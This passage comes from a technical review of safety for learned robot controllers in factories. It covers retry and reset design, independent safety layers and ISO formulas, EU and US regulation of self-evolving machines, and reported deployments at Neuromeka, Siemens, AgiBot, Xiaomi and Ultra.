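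A larger command may also make a hot motor work harder and heat up further. Sagar and Senanayake say that their design does not establish safety under stress. Such corrections can still keep a factory line running until a technician arrives, provided the factory also records ρ. It might schedule a repair when ρ reaches 0.8 and stop the robot at 0.7, while the robot can still do the task.

### Resets

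Learning by trial and error can require thousands of resets, usually one for every episode. At 20 seconds each, 5,000 manual resets would take about 28 hours, and the person doing them would risk injury each time they reached into the robot's workspace.

In some tasks, the robot can do the reset itself as part of its practice. After inserting a peg, for example, it can practise pulling it out. A second robot can also do the resetting, as in the air hockey experiment. More generally, a robot can train a reset policy alongside its task policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe earlier work that did this, in which the task policy learned only behaviour that the robot could undo. They consider a full reset often impractical, so their method, Recovery RL, returns the robot only to a nearby safe state.

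An automatic reset has to be very reliable. If each attempt and reset takes 50 seconds, a robot can complete 576 cycles in an eight-hour night. If the reset works 99% of the time, the chance that the robot runs all night without getting stuck is 0.99^576, or about 0.3%. With a reset that works 99.9% of the time, the chance is 56%.

Whether a state is recoverable depends on who is trying to recover it. A ball on the floor is out of reach for an arm bolted to a table, but a person can put it back in seconds. No one can restore a broken glass. Li and colleagues say that simple rules and learned resets cannot easily handle objects that are out of reach or broken. Shin and colleagues excluded objects that had fallen outside the workspace, physical damage and severely blocked views, so their 74% success rate covers only failures that the robot could in principle repair.

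In simulation, Wen and colleagues could return to exactly the same moment to try each repair. Before each of 360 trials on their real robot, they had to put the objects back by hand and replay the arm's earlier movements, which only approximately recreated the situation.

### How many retries?

A robot inserting a cable presses on the connector at every attempt, and no number of attempts will clear a blocked hole.

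Suppose that 80% of jams come from slight misalignment and 20% from a cause that no retry can fix, such as a defective connector or a sensor that has drifted too far. A retry succeeds 60% of the time if the cause is misalignment. Each failed retry makes misalignment a less likely explanation. After k failed retries, its probability is

0.8 × 0.4^k / (0.8 × 0.4^k + 0.2)

Calling a person takes two minutes, so a successful retry saves 120 seconds. A retry takes 5 seconds and has a 2% chance of causing damage that adds a ten-minute delay, so it uses an average of 5 + 0.02 × 600 = 17 seconds.

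| Retry | Probability of misalignment | Chance of success | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 48% | 58 s |
| 2 | 62% | 37% | 44 s |
| 3 | 39% | 23% | 28 s |
| 4 | 20% | 12% | 15 s |

A fourth retry loses more time than it saves, so the robot should stop after three. By then it has cleared about 75% of jams. If the damage meant an hour's delay instead, a retry would take up 77 seconds on average, and the robot should call a person at once. The retry limit should therefore depend on the part as well as the robot. Landeg and Tambe tried caps of one to five retreats per episode and found no clear difference in success, but they ran their trials in simulation and did not count force or wear.

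The calculation also depends on the robot correctly identifying its state. A rule that checks only force would count an empty gripper as a successful insertion, so the robot should confirm that it is holding the cable before each retry. A retry rule must never clear a protective stop, because a person, rather than a jam, may have triggered it.

Retries can hide a decline even when their number is sensibly limited. Suppose 5% of cables jam on the first attempt, 4% from misalignment and 1% from defective connectors. With up to three retries, the robot completes 98.7% of insertions. Then a fixture works loose, and misalignment rises to 14%. The robot still completes 98.1%, a drop few managers would notice, but 15% of cables now jam on the first attempt. Over 10,000 cables, the number of retries rises from about 920 to 2,480, and each retry risks damage.

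Counting jams would reveal the problem quickly. If a factory checks the robot whenever 20 or more of the last 200 cables jam on the first attempt, a batch of 200 has about a 0.3% chance of causing a false alarm at the normal jam rate of 5%. At a jam rate of 15%, the batch has about a 98% chance of triggering the check. With a 30-second cycle, 200 cables take 100 minutes.

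## Protections outside the learned controller, and rules for machines that change

Factories protect people with a separate safety layer, running on its own hardware, that can slow a robot or cut the power to its motors whatever the robot's policy commands. The principle is older than learned controllers, since ordinary robot programs contain bugs too. It suits learned controllers well because nobody can list every command a neural network might give. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) argues that a VLA must not control an industrial robot without certified safety mechanisms and emergency stops around it.

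Engineers can then assume the worst of the policy, such as that it will swing the arm at full speed towards the nearest person. A safety layer designed for that case still works after the policy changes, as long as neither the policy nor its training can alter the layer's settings.

### The independent layer

Factories choose from several protections and often combine them:

- Guards are fences and covers. An interlock, a switch on the gate, stops the robot when someone opens it.
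- Safety-rated limits cap the arm's speed and the space it may enter. A dedicated processor checks them, usually against duplicate sensors.
- Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot as a person approaches.
- Power and force limiting lets a moving robot touch people, but only gently enough not to injure them.

A violation triggers a protective stop, which needs no human action. A person who presses the red button triggers an emergency stop.

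The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025, which has one part for the robot and another for the complete application. The 2025 edition incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that gives limits for robots that share a space with people. Gao and colleagues point out that certified components are not enough, because conformity depends on the whole system in its operating conditions. For example, an arm with excellent force limits is still dangerous if it holds a knife.

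Engineers can also build the same limits into the task controller. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does this with the kind of safety filter described earlier. The filter should reduce the number of protective stops, but it can't replace the independent layer because it runs on the task computer and fails when that computer does.

### How far away a person must be

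In speed and separation monitoring, the robot must always be able to stop before a person reaches it. The minimum gap is called the protective separation distance. With constant speeds, the formula in ISO/TS 15066 and ISO 10218:2025 is

S_p = v_h · (T_r + T_s) + v_r · T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- v_h is the speed at which the person approaches. If no sensor measures it, engineers assume 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.
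- T_r is the time from detecting the person to the start of braking, and T_s is the time that braking takes.
- v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, and S_s is the distance it travels while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, meaning how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

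Suppose an arm moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 m. Let C be 0.10 m, Z_d 0.05 m and Z_r 0.01 m. Then

S_p = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 1.05 m

The person's walking accounts for 0.64 m of this. The robot can work closer to the person if it slows down. With the same braking strength, it may move at 0.7 m/s when the person is 0.8 m away and must stand still at 0.32 m.

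The required separation distance depends heavily on how quickly the robot reacts and brakes. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.24 m, before adding C and Z_d, for a UR10e arm that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in another 100 milliseconds. The robot in *Safe physical HRI* (2019) needed 0.53 seconds to react and stop, so the person's movement alone required 0.85 m. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 m for a small arm with a reach of only 0.5 m.

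Slower perception therefore requires more floor space. If a neural network takes an extra 0.2 seconds to find the person in the example, the required gap grows by 0.2 × (1.6 + 1), or 0.52 m.

Factories usually use simpler equipment. According to Thumm and colleagues, the common choice is a light curtain, a row of beams around the workspace that stops the robot when someone crosses it. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a version with three zones, in which the robot runs at full speed, runs at reduced speed or stops, depending on where the person is.

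### When contact is allowed

Power and force limiting replaces the minimum distance with a maximum speed. The limit follows from the earlier formula for the peak force when an arm hits a surface, v·√(k·m), with k now the stiffness of the body part and a combined mass μ in place of m:

v_max = F_max / √(μ · k)

Here F_max is the permitted force. The combined mass μ comes from 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h, where m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. With a force limit of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, and effective masses of 10 kg for the robot and 40 kg for the body part, μ is 8 kg and the robot may move at up to 0.63 m/s. If the robot picks up a part that doubles its effective mass, the speed limit falls to 0.49 m/s.

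The calculation assumes that the person can recoil. ISO/TS 15066 sets lower force limits for clamping, for example when a robot pins a hand against a table. It also limits pressure, because a narrow edge concentrates the same force on a small area.

### How reliable the safety layer has to be

Safety equipment can fail too. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, grades each safety function by its average rate of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to work when someone needs it.

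| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them, in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The required level depends on how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. The usual target for robots has been level d, with a design in which no single fault disables the function. If 1,000 robots each had one function that only just met level d, one of those functions would fail about every six weeks. A failure would injure someone only if they were in the way before a technician or a self-test found the fault.

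Establishing a switch's level by testing could take a thousand years, so engineers calculate it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) sets out the calculation, which combines the system's redundancy, the failure rates of its parts, the share of dangerous failures that self-tests detect, and its resistance to faults that disable both channels at once. These shared faults limit how much duplication can help. Suppose each of two contactors, the heavy switches that cut motor power, fails dangerously once in a million hours. If a tenth of those failures affect both, which is the paper's cautious assumption, the pair fails together about once in ten million hours, even if two separate failures are very unlikely to coincide.

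Retraining a policy can change these figures even if the safety layer stays the same, because contactors wear out with use. Suppose 10% of a type of contactor have failed dangerously after a million operations, and a robot makes 20 protective stops an hour for 6,000 hours a year. Its contactors reach a million operations in 8.3 years. If a new policy moves the robot closer to people and causes five times as many stops, they reach a million in 1.7 years. The factory should therefore count protective stops after every update and use the count to decide when to replace the contactors.

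### When stopping is dangerous

Engineers distinguish three stop categories, which come from the electrical standard IEC 60204-1:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors at once.
- Category 1 brings the robot to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the robot to a controlled stop and leaves the power on, so the motors can hold the position.

Cutting the power to a fixed arm is usually safe because brakes lock its joints, but what the arm is holding can still cause problems. A vacuum gripper may drop its load when the pump stops, and a robot that halts while soldering leaves a hot iron on the board. By contrast, a coding agent can usually stop between two commands and leave, at worst, a half-finished file.

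Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends deciding in advance how a robot should break off each action, then withdrawing its permission to act at random moments and comparing what it does with the plan. For soldering, the plan might be to lift the iron before stopping, unless a person is in the way.

Walking robots are harder to stop safely because they need power to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting power to a 150-pound (68 kg) humanoid can cause a fall more dangerous than the original hazard. If a rigid body 1.75 m tall topples from its feet, its top hits the ground at about 7 m/s. A real humanoid would probably crumple and land more slowly, but it could still hurt anyone beside it.

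*Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics' own account, describes how the company encountered this problem with its humanoid robot, Digit. An early version had only a remote emergency stop. The company added an external safety controller, but Digit fell if it lost communication with the controller. Agility then put a safety controller on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop, which it also uses when communication fails. Even so, Digit has worked behind barriers wherever its movement or a fall could endanger people. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Digit's successor, designed to work without a cage, is due to ship in 2027.

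A walking robot may also need a lot of room to stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, from the manual for its RBQ robot, tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground and possibly more on slopes. That is nearly the whole separation distance in the example above, without allowing for the person's movement.

No published ISO standard covers these machines in factories. According to the proposal for a new one, on the website of the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the one for personal-care robots does not apply to industry. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year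 timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), so it should appear around mid-2028.

Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who chairs the working group, told MIT Technology Review that the group wants to standardise the goal and let each company choose how to reach it. A robot might have a set time to reach a safe state, for example by putting down its load and getting onto all fours before it switches off. This approach makes sense for machines with such different bodies, but it makes people's safety depend partly on the robot's balance controller. If that controller is learned, engineers can no longer assume that the safety layer may simply override it.

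### Learned perception inside the safety layer

A light curtain detects when something crosses a line, but it can't tell a worker from a pallet. Companies therefore want to use neural networks to detect people, which would put a learned component inside the safety layer.

NVIDIA (2026) announced such a system, Halos for Robotics, on 22 June 2026. It includes a computer, an operating system and a template for safety applications, and Agility is the first company to use parts of it. The computer has a separate section for safety functions, with its own power and clock. NVIDIA describes how the template works with cameras mounted around a warehouse:

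1. Neural networks detect and track people and vehicles in the video.
2. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and scenes unlike those in the training data.
3. Another program combines the views from several cameras and discards reports that are uncertain or out of date.
4. A conventional program with a fixed set of states, running on the separate section, decides whether to slow the robot, stop it or switch off some of its own protections.

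NVIDIA's example of the last option is a driverless forklift loading a trailer. The forklift's own sensors mistake the trailer walls for obstacles, so it slows down or stops. When the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, Halos mutes the forklift's safety system and lets it work at full speed. If a worker enters, or the monitor flags a bad image, Halos turns the safety system back on.

A camera system that only adds stops leaves a person it misses no worse off than before, but one that mutes other protections removes the sensors that would otherwise have stopped the forklift. The monitor reduces the risk from muting, but it may not flag a worker crouching behind a pallet under normal lighting as unusual.

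The main objection is that a learned safety function needs its own proof. A certificate for the computer shows that its circuits will detect their own faults, but not that the network running on them will recognise a crouching worker. At the June launch, the certification company TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the Halos platform for certification readiness. It had also inspected the forklift system as a safety concept, which is much less than certifying an installed product. NVIDIA runs a lab that inspects how customers have integrated Halos, but outside bodies issue the final certificates.

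*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) shows what part of a proof could look like. Its network predicts a region that should contain each of a person's joints, and the robot moves only if its path avoids those regions. The rate of dangerous failures per hour is then

PFH_D = N · P(F) · P(D | F)

N is the number of checks per hour, P(F) is the chance that a joint lies outside its predicted region, and P(D | F) is the chance that such an error leads to contact. The researchers measure P(F) on test recordings. To find P(D | F), they replay the failed predictions at random positions around the robot and random points in its work.

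With ten checks a second, N is 36,000. If one error in 1,000 leads to contact, reaching level d requires fewer than one error in 36 million checks. By the 3/N rule from earlier, showing this takes about 108 million checks without an error, or 3,000 hours. That is far more practical than three million hours of accident-free work, but the figure depends heavily on the estimate of one in 1,000. Checks a tenth of a second apart are not independent evidence, because they show almost the same scene. Retraining the network also restarts the count. Even a good result would not establish level d by itself, because ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable architecture, self-tests and measures against software faults.

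### What European law requires of machines that change

Approval traditionally applies to a machine whose behaviour stays the same. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, is the European Union's first machinery law to deal directly with machines that learn. It applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, but a machine on trial on a production line would not normally qualify.

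The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way the manufacturer intends. For control systems with what the law calls "self-evolving behaviour or logic", there are further requirements:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time.
- If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year.

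The law forbids any machine or its operators from changing settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this explicitly includes the learning phase. A log must also record each version of the safety software for five years after its upload.

Most manufacturers can assess their own machines, but the European Parliament's summary lists six categories that always need an outside assessor. Two involve machine learning. One is safety components with self-evolving behaviour, and the other is machines with such a safety function built in, where the outside assessment covers only the learned safety system. A robot whose policy learns to insert cables falls into neither category if conventional equipment keeps people safe, so manufacturers have a good reason to keep learning out of the safety layer.

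The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025) argues that it covers any safety function that came from machine learning, even if its parameters never change after sale. Intertek sells outside assessments of such functions, so it benefits from a broad reading. The regulation's references to a learning phase and to later evolution suggest a narrower reading that covers only systems that keep changing. However, a network with fixed parameters can also fail in ways its makers did not foresee, and a manufacturer that relies on the narrower reading to skip outside assessment is taking a legal risk.

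A new policy does not always require a new approval. The law defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain kinds of new protection. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. A planned update within the original risk assessment would not count. But a factory might well legally become the manufacturer if it retrains its robot to handle a much heavier part and then needs new guards and changes to the safety controls.

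### The AI Act after its 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act originally applied alongside the machinery rules, so a learned safety component could have needed to satisfy both. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery.

The requirements have moved to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add rules to it that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Those rules must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

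EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, expects in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that manufacturers will no longer need two separate assessments, but says this depends on what the Commission writes. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety standards, describes the change in *Digital Omnibus on AI* as a late proposal that remained contentious for a long time. The Machinery Regulation will apply without these additions for up to 18 months from January 2027. Its rules on self-evolving behaviour will already be in force, so learned safety functions will still be regulated.

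### The United States and China

No US federal agency approves industrial robots before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers. It has no standard specific to robots, so it relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding, and on employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards.

The detailed requirements are in ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218:2025. The standard is voluntary, but OSHA can use it as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard, and customers can require it in their contracts. A US factory may therefore have the same fences and speed limits as a European one. US and EU rules differ most on learned safety functions, because the US has no equivalent of the EU's compulsory outside assessment.

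China is moving towards mandatory rules for humanoid robots. On 2 December 2026, Xinhua reported that the industry ministry would seek comments on plans for a compulsory standard on the robots' ethical design and eight others, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety. These are plans to write standards, so they impose no requirements yet.

### Frozen policies, staged updates and fixed limits

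The simplest way to keep an approval valid is to freeze the policy. The factory tests one version, records exactly which software is installed, and runs nothing else. It also has to freeze or limit any memory that affects the robot's behaviour. But a frozen policy cannot adapt as parts change and gears wear.

Engineers can update a robot's controller in stages, testing each new version on recorded failures and in simulation, then on a fenced robot, then on one production robot, and only then on the rest, while keeping the old version ready. They should compare more than the success rate, since a new version can succeed more often while pushing harder or moving closer to people.

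Protective stops are useful for this comparison because they are common enough to count. Suppose the old policy causes two an hour, or 16 in an eight-hour shift, and engineers reject any update that causes 25 or more in one shift. If stops occur at random, an update with the same stop rate has about a 2% chance of being rejected, and one that doubles the rate has about a 91% chance. One shift is therefore usually enough to detect a doubling, but it provides almost no evidence about dangerous failures that happen once in a million hours.

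In the third option, the policy keeps learning inside limits it cannot alter, such as a fence, a maximum speed and a maximum force. This fits the EU requirement that a machine stay within its defined task and movement space. Engineers must set the limits for the worst policy that training could produce, including its highest speed and heaviest load, so the robot may work more slowly or need more room than it would with a tested, frozen policy. Limits chosen to protect people also do little to protect the product.

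A factory can combine the three by letting robots learn continuously in a fenced cell while engineers periodically freeze a version, test it and release it to robots that work near people. Changes to the safety layer need stricter treatment. If an update alters the network that detects people, the factory has to reassess the safety function before anyone relies on it, even if the robot does its task exactly as before.

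## What factory deployments have shown

Few companies have published enough about a learned controller on a production line for outsiders to judge it. The two most detailed accounts come from Neuromeka and Siemens. Neuromeka's robot worked well for five hours, but Siemens's did not work well enough. AgiBot and Longcheer have run more robots for much longer but have released little beyond totals. All these figures come from the companies themselves.

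### Neuromeka: soldering cables to motors

Neuromeka makes electric motors at its factory in Pohang, South Korea. Machines already did most of the work, but a person inserted three cables into each motor's circuit board and soldered them. Kim and colleagues gave this job to a two-armed robot with a gripper on one arm and a soldering iron on the other. An ordinary program sets the order of the steps and replays fixed movements wherever the parts are in a known place. Learned controllers handle only three steps: picking up the motor, inserting a cable and guiding the iron to the joint.

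The training data came to about 41 minutes in total, with less than 20 minutes for any one task. This makes the work sound easier than it was, because the team spent over a year developing the system. The cable-insertion controller went through five versions:

1. A conventional controller relied on depth cameras, which were not accurate enough.
2. Reinforcement learning on the real robot, using the HIL-SERL method, often settled on poor solutions. It needed a lot of human help, and exploration repeatedly damaged the tips of the cables and the soldering iron.
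3. A policy that imitated demonstrations from full camera images had a low success rate, partly because cables that were already soldered confused it.
4. A policy that used only the part of the image around the hole did better, but cables still got stuck in ways the cameras could not show.
5. The final version added the load cell under the motor, which detects a stuck cable and triggers the retreat of 2.5 to 4 mm.

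If the robot hasn't inserted the cable when time runs out, it throws the cable away and takes a new one. This happened about three times during the factory run, or in 0.9% of insertions.

In 5 hours and 10 minutes, the robot finished 108 motors, with 324 cables. Without pauses it took 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for experienced workers. Pauses for people nearby raised the average to about 172 seconds. The total time excludes three stoppages, one when solder jammed in its feeder and two when the operator forgot to load cables, which the robot could not detect. Although slower than experienced workers, the robot frees the operator for other jobs, and Kim and colleagues estimate that it would raise the factory's motor output by about 5%.

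### Two cables that came back out

Two of the 324 operations failed, both in the same way. The tip of the cable caught on the rim of the hole, and the robot kept pushing until the bent cable snapped in and vibrated. The cable was fully inserted for a moment, so the success detector fired and the program immediately stopped the insertion. The cable then settled partly out of the hole. The load cell did not prevent this, presumably because a thin cable bends before it pushes back hard.

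The detector is part of the policy, which outputs a probability of success along with each movement. It learned to estimate this probability from the demonstrations, in which the last 0.4 seconds of each counted as success. An earlier version had the opposite fault and sometimes failed to recognise a finished insertion, so the team added demonstrations in which the cable stayed in place.

Operators found both bad joints in their normal checks, which include measuring the electrical resistance and hanging 2.5 kg from the cables for a minute. Each repair took about 47 seconds. After the run, Kim and colleagues changed the program, without retraining, so that the success signal must last half a second to count. They also added a check for failed solder joints, but it detected only 78% of them in tests, so operators still need to inspect the motors.

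Two failures in 324 is a rate of 0.6%. The exact 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.07% to 2.2%, because there were so few failures. An eight-hour shift at the same pace would cover about 500 cables, so a factory manager could expect anything from one failure every two or three shifts to 11 per shift.

Neuromeka's success rate of 99.4% is per cable, but the failure rate per motor matters more to a customer. Both failures involved black cables, and each motor has only one, so two of the 108 motors (1.9%, with an interval from 0.2% to 6.5%) had a bad joint. Both intervals assume that later motors resemble these ones, so a batch with stiffer cables could have a failure rate well outside them.

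### Five hours without a fence

The robot worked without a fence, although someone came every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts or take motors away. A laser scanner measured the space around the table, and a neural network used the scans to estimate where people or other obstacles were ten times a second. The robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed when something came near the table and stopped when something entered the working area. The arms also have their own collision stop. Kim and colleagues describe the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

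No injuries were reported in the five hours. By the 3/N rule, which gives a 95% upper limit, this shows only that injuries happen less often than about once every 1.7 hours. Workers made roughly 21 to 26 visits in that time. Even if the monitor reacted correctly to every visit, its true miss rate could be as high as about one in eight.

The run does show that people and the robot can share a table without slowing production much. Kim and colleagues replayed recordings from the production of ten motors and found that the monitor added 9% to production time. A conventional rule that stops the robot whenever anything comes within 20 cm of the table would have added 23%.

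Their calculation of impact energy is better evidence about injuries than the five hours are. At the reduced speed, the faster arm carries at most 0.295 joules. That is below the limits they used for a hand (0.49 joules) and a chest (1.60 joules), but well above the limit for a face (0.11 joules). They considered contact with the face unlikely because the robot works between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, but a worker who bends down to look at a joint could easily put their face there. To meet the face limit, the arm would have to slow to 43% of its normal speed instead of 70%. The calculation assumes that the monitor has already detected the person and slowed the arm.

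### Siemens: packing transparent bags

Siemens gave a learned policy much more of the job. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot at the company's factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot has to pick a transparent bag from a pile and tuck it, with the manual and cable inside, into the gap beside the product in a cardboard box. Nothing may stick up above the product, or the box won't close flat. For the policy, the team fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, on demonstrations.

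The team began in a laboratory with about 900 episodes, mainly to find a packing method that people could demonstrate consistently by remote control. A human packer shakes the bag to settle its contents at the bottom, then curls it into the gap. Operators found both movements hard to demonstrate. Shaking was also a problem for the VLA, which has no memory and so cannot track a repeated movement. They settled on lifting the bag, letting gravity pull the contents down, and pressing the bag into place with the second arm.

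They then had about two weeks in the factory, and made the task harder in three rounds:

- 693 episodes used fewer bags, with their contents already settled and no need to move a bag before grasping it.
- 199 episodes added bags that the robot had to reposition first.
- 1,401 episodes used full bins of jumbled bags, as in production.

After each round, the team fine-tuned the original model on all the data so far and tested it. They moved on only once the policy succeeded at least 70% of the time. Between rounds, they recorded another 242 episodes of recovery from failures they had seen, such as picking up several bags. The total was 2,535 episodes, or about ten hours.

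In the final tests, the robot tried to empty bins of 30 bags, with one minute for each attempt. The table covers the two trials with fully jumbled bags. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some attempts went wrong in several ways.

| Failure | Share of failed attempts | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Contents left on top of the product | 65% | Small parts hidden under the manual, or a plug that caught on it |
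| Several bags grasped | 23% | Edges of transparent bags hard to tell apart |
| Bag not fully in the box | 15% | Blocked camera view, or a bad grasp earlier |
| Poor or failed grasp | 15% | Gripper not deep enough, at a bad angle, or closed on the contents |

Zhu and colleagues write that the success rates "did not meet expectations", but they do not publish them. The shares of failures reported for the separate trials include 23% and 7.7%, which are 3 in 13 and 1 in 13, so each trial may have had 13 failures. With about 30 attempts per trial, the robot would have succeeded about 57% of the time. Twenty-six failures per trial would fit the percentages equally well and would mean a success rate of about 13%. Even the higher figure is below the 70% that the team had required between rounds.

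The 65% share is based on only 26 failed attempts, so the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 83%. Leftover contents were probably the most common problem, but the order of the others is uncertain.

### Why staged failures taught less

To record a recovery, an operator steered the robot into a failed state and then demonstrated how to get out of it. Zhu and colleagues warn that these states may differ from those the policy reaches on its own.

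For example, an operator who stages the mistake of picking up two bags knows that there are two and may well hold them where both are visible. The policy picks up two because it can't detect the edge between them, so its camera images may look almost the same as for a correct grasp. The policy may also have approached the bags from a different angle than the operator did, so that they hang differently from the gripper. Training on the staged version teaches the robot to recover from a double grasp that is easy to see.

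DAgger avoids this mismatch. Neuromeka's corrections also avoided it, since they began from failures the policy caused. Zhu and colleagues recommend a similar approach for future deployments, in which an operator takes over when the policy goes wrong.

Takeovers would probably not have solved the whole problem. The team traced a large share of the failures to cameras with a poor view, and a demonstration cannot help a policy find a cable that is hidden in every image. They suggest using the second arm's wrist camera for another view.

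### AgiBot and Longcheer: a public test

AgiBot has made the strongest claims about learning in a factory. When it announced its pilot with Longcheer in November 2025, it claimed that robots could learn a new skill on the line within tens of minutes and that they completed 100% of their tasks over extended operation. The Robot Report does not give the number of attempts, and AgiBot described the conditions as "near-production". The claim of fast learning is plausible because AgiBot's chief scientist, Jianlan Luo, also led the work on HIL-SERL, although Neuromeka tried that method and abandoned it.

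AgiBot has since publicly shown a different kind of task. Its G2, a humanoid on wheels, takes finished tablet computers from a conveyor, places them in testing machines and sorts them by test result. This needs accuracy to within millimetres, while the gap for Neuromeka's cable is less than one millimetre.

In April 2026, AgiBot (2026) reported more than 140 hours of operation at Longcheer's factory in Nanchang, with downtime below 4% and a success rate "over 99%". In a newswire version of the statement issued the next day, AgiBot (2026) gave the rate as over 99.9%, which allows only a tenth as many failures. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports a run of 2,283 tasks without an error. If that count is right, the failure rate under those conditions was probably below about 0.13%.

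AgiBot then broadcast the robots at work from 23 to 28 June, exposing them to more scrutiny than most companies accept. According to AgiBot (2026), they worked for more than 64 hours and performed 64,828 tasks with a success rate of 99.99%, while the line produced 17,625 tablets. It is unclear what the 99.99% refers to. If it refers to tasks, there were between four and nine failures. The journalist Zhang Yushuo (2026), in *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, applies the same figure to tablets, which would mean one or two failures.

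Zhang also describes a failure that AgiBot's summary leaves out. Early in the broadcast, a robot lost communication with a testing machine, two tablets ended up stacked, and someone had to step in. The robot reported the fault, moved to another station and was working again about two minutes later. The success rate briefly fell to about 99.96%.

Before the broadcast, the robots worked on a secondary line from December and joined the main one in March. By June, engineers from the two companies had found and fixed about 60 problems. In some cases a robot misread its sensors and collided with something, and in others mismatched communication protocols caused commands to be lost. The companies have not said what the robots hit, or how hard. Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, told Zhang that every new application still needs training by algorithm engineers. The claim that the robots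 learn within tens of minutes could still be true, since the engineers could prepare for weeks before a short training run, but the need for engineers makes it less impressive.

AgiBot has not published how it defines success, how many times people stepped in, or whether any policy changed during the six days. In its April statement, the company lists reinforcement learning among its methods but doesn't say when or where the training took place. The broadcast is good evidence that the robots can do this job reliably with engineers nearby, but not that they learned on the line.

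The companies seem satisfied with the robots. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026) reports that eight G2 robots covered the tablet inspection section by May. In November, AgiBot and another manufacturer, Lens Technology, announced plans to put dozens more on smartphone testing lines, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026).

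### Xiaomi and Ultra

Xiaomi has published lower success rates than AgiBot. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) reports that two of its humanoids completed about 90% of their tasks in a three-hour trial at its electric car plant in March 2026. By July, success at loading nuts had risen from 90.2% to 98%, or one failure in every 50 attempts, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). Xiaomi puts this one percentage point below human workers. The success rate was 90% on two newer tasks, sorting side panels and folding parts bins. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that the company did not give the number of parts, the cycle time or how much of the work was autonomous.

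Ultra, an American company whose robots pack orders in warehouses, is more open about human help. In Physical Intelligence's *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (2026), Ultra describes a full shift at a customer's site with 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes in eight hours. Remote staff take over when the robot has difficulty, and their corrections become training data for the next version of its policy. The policy on the robot changes only when that new version arrives.

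### Comparing the evidence

| | Neuromeka | Siemens | AgiBot and Longcheer | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data for the task | 41 minutes | About 10 hours in the factory, after laboratory work | Not published | Not published |
| Who judged success | The policy's detector, then operators with physical tests | Siemens staff | Not published | Not published |
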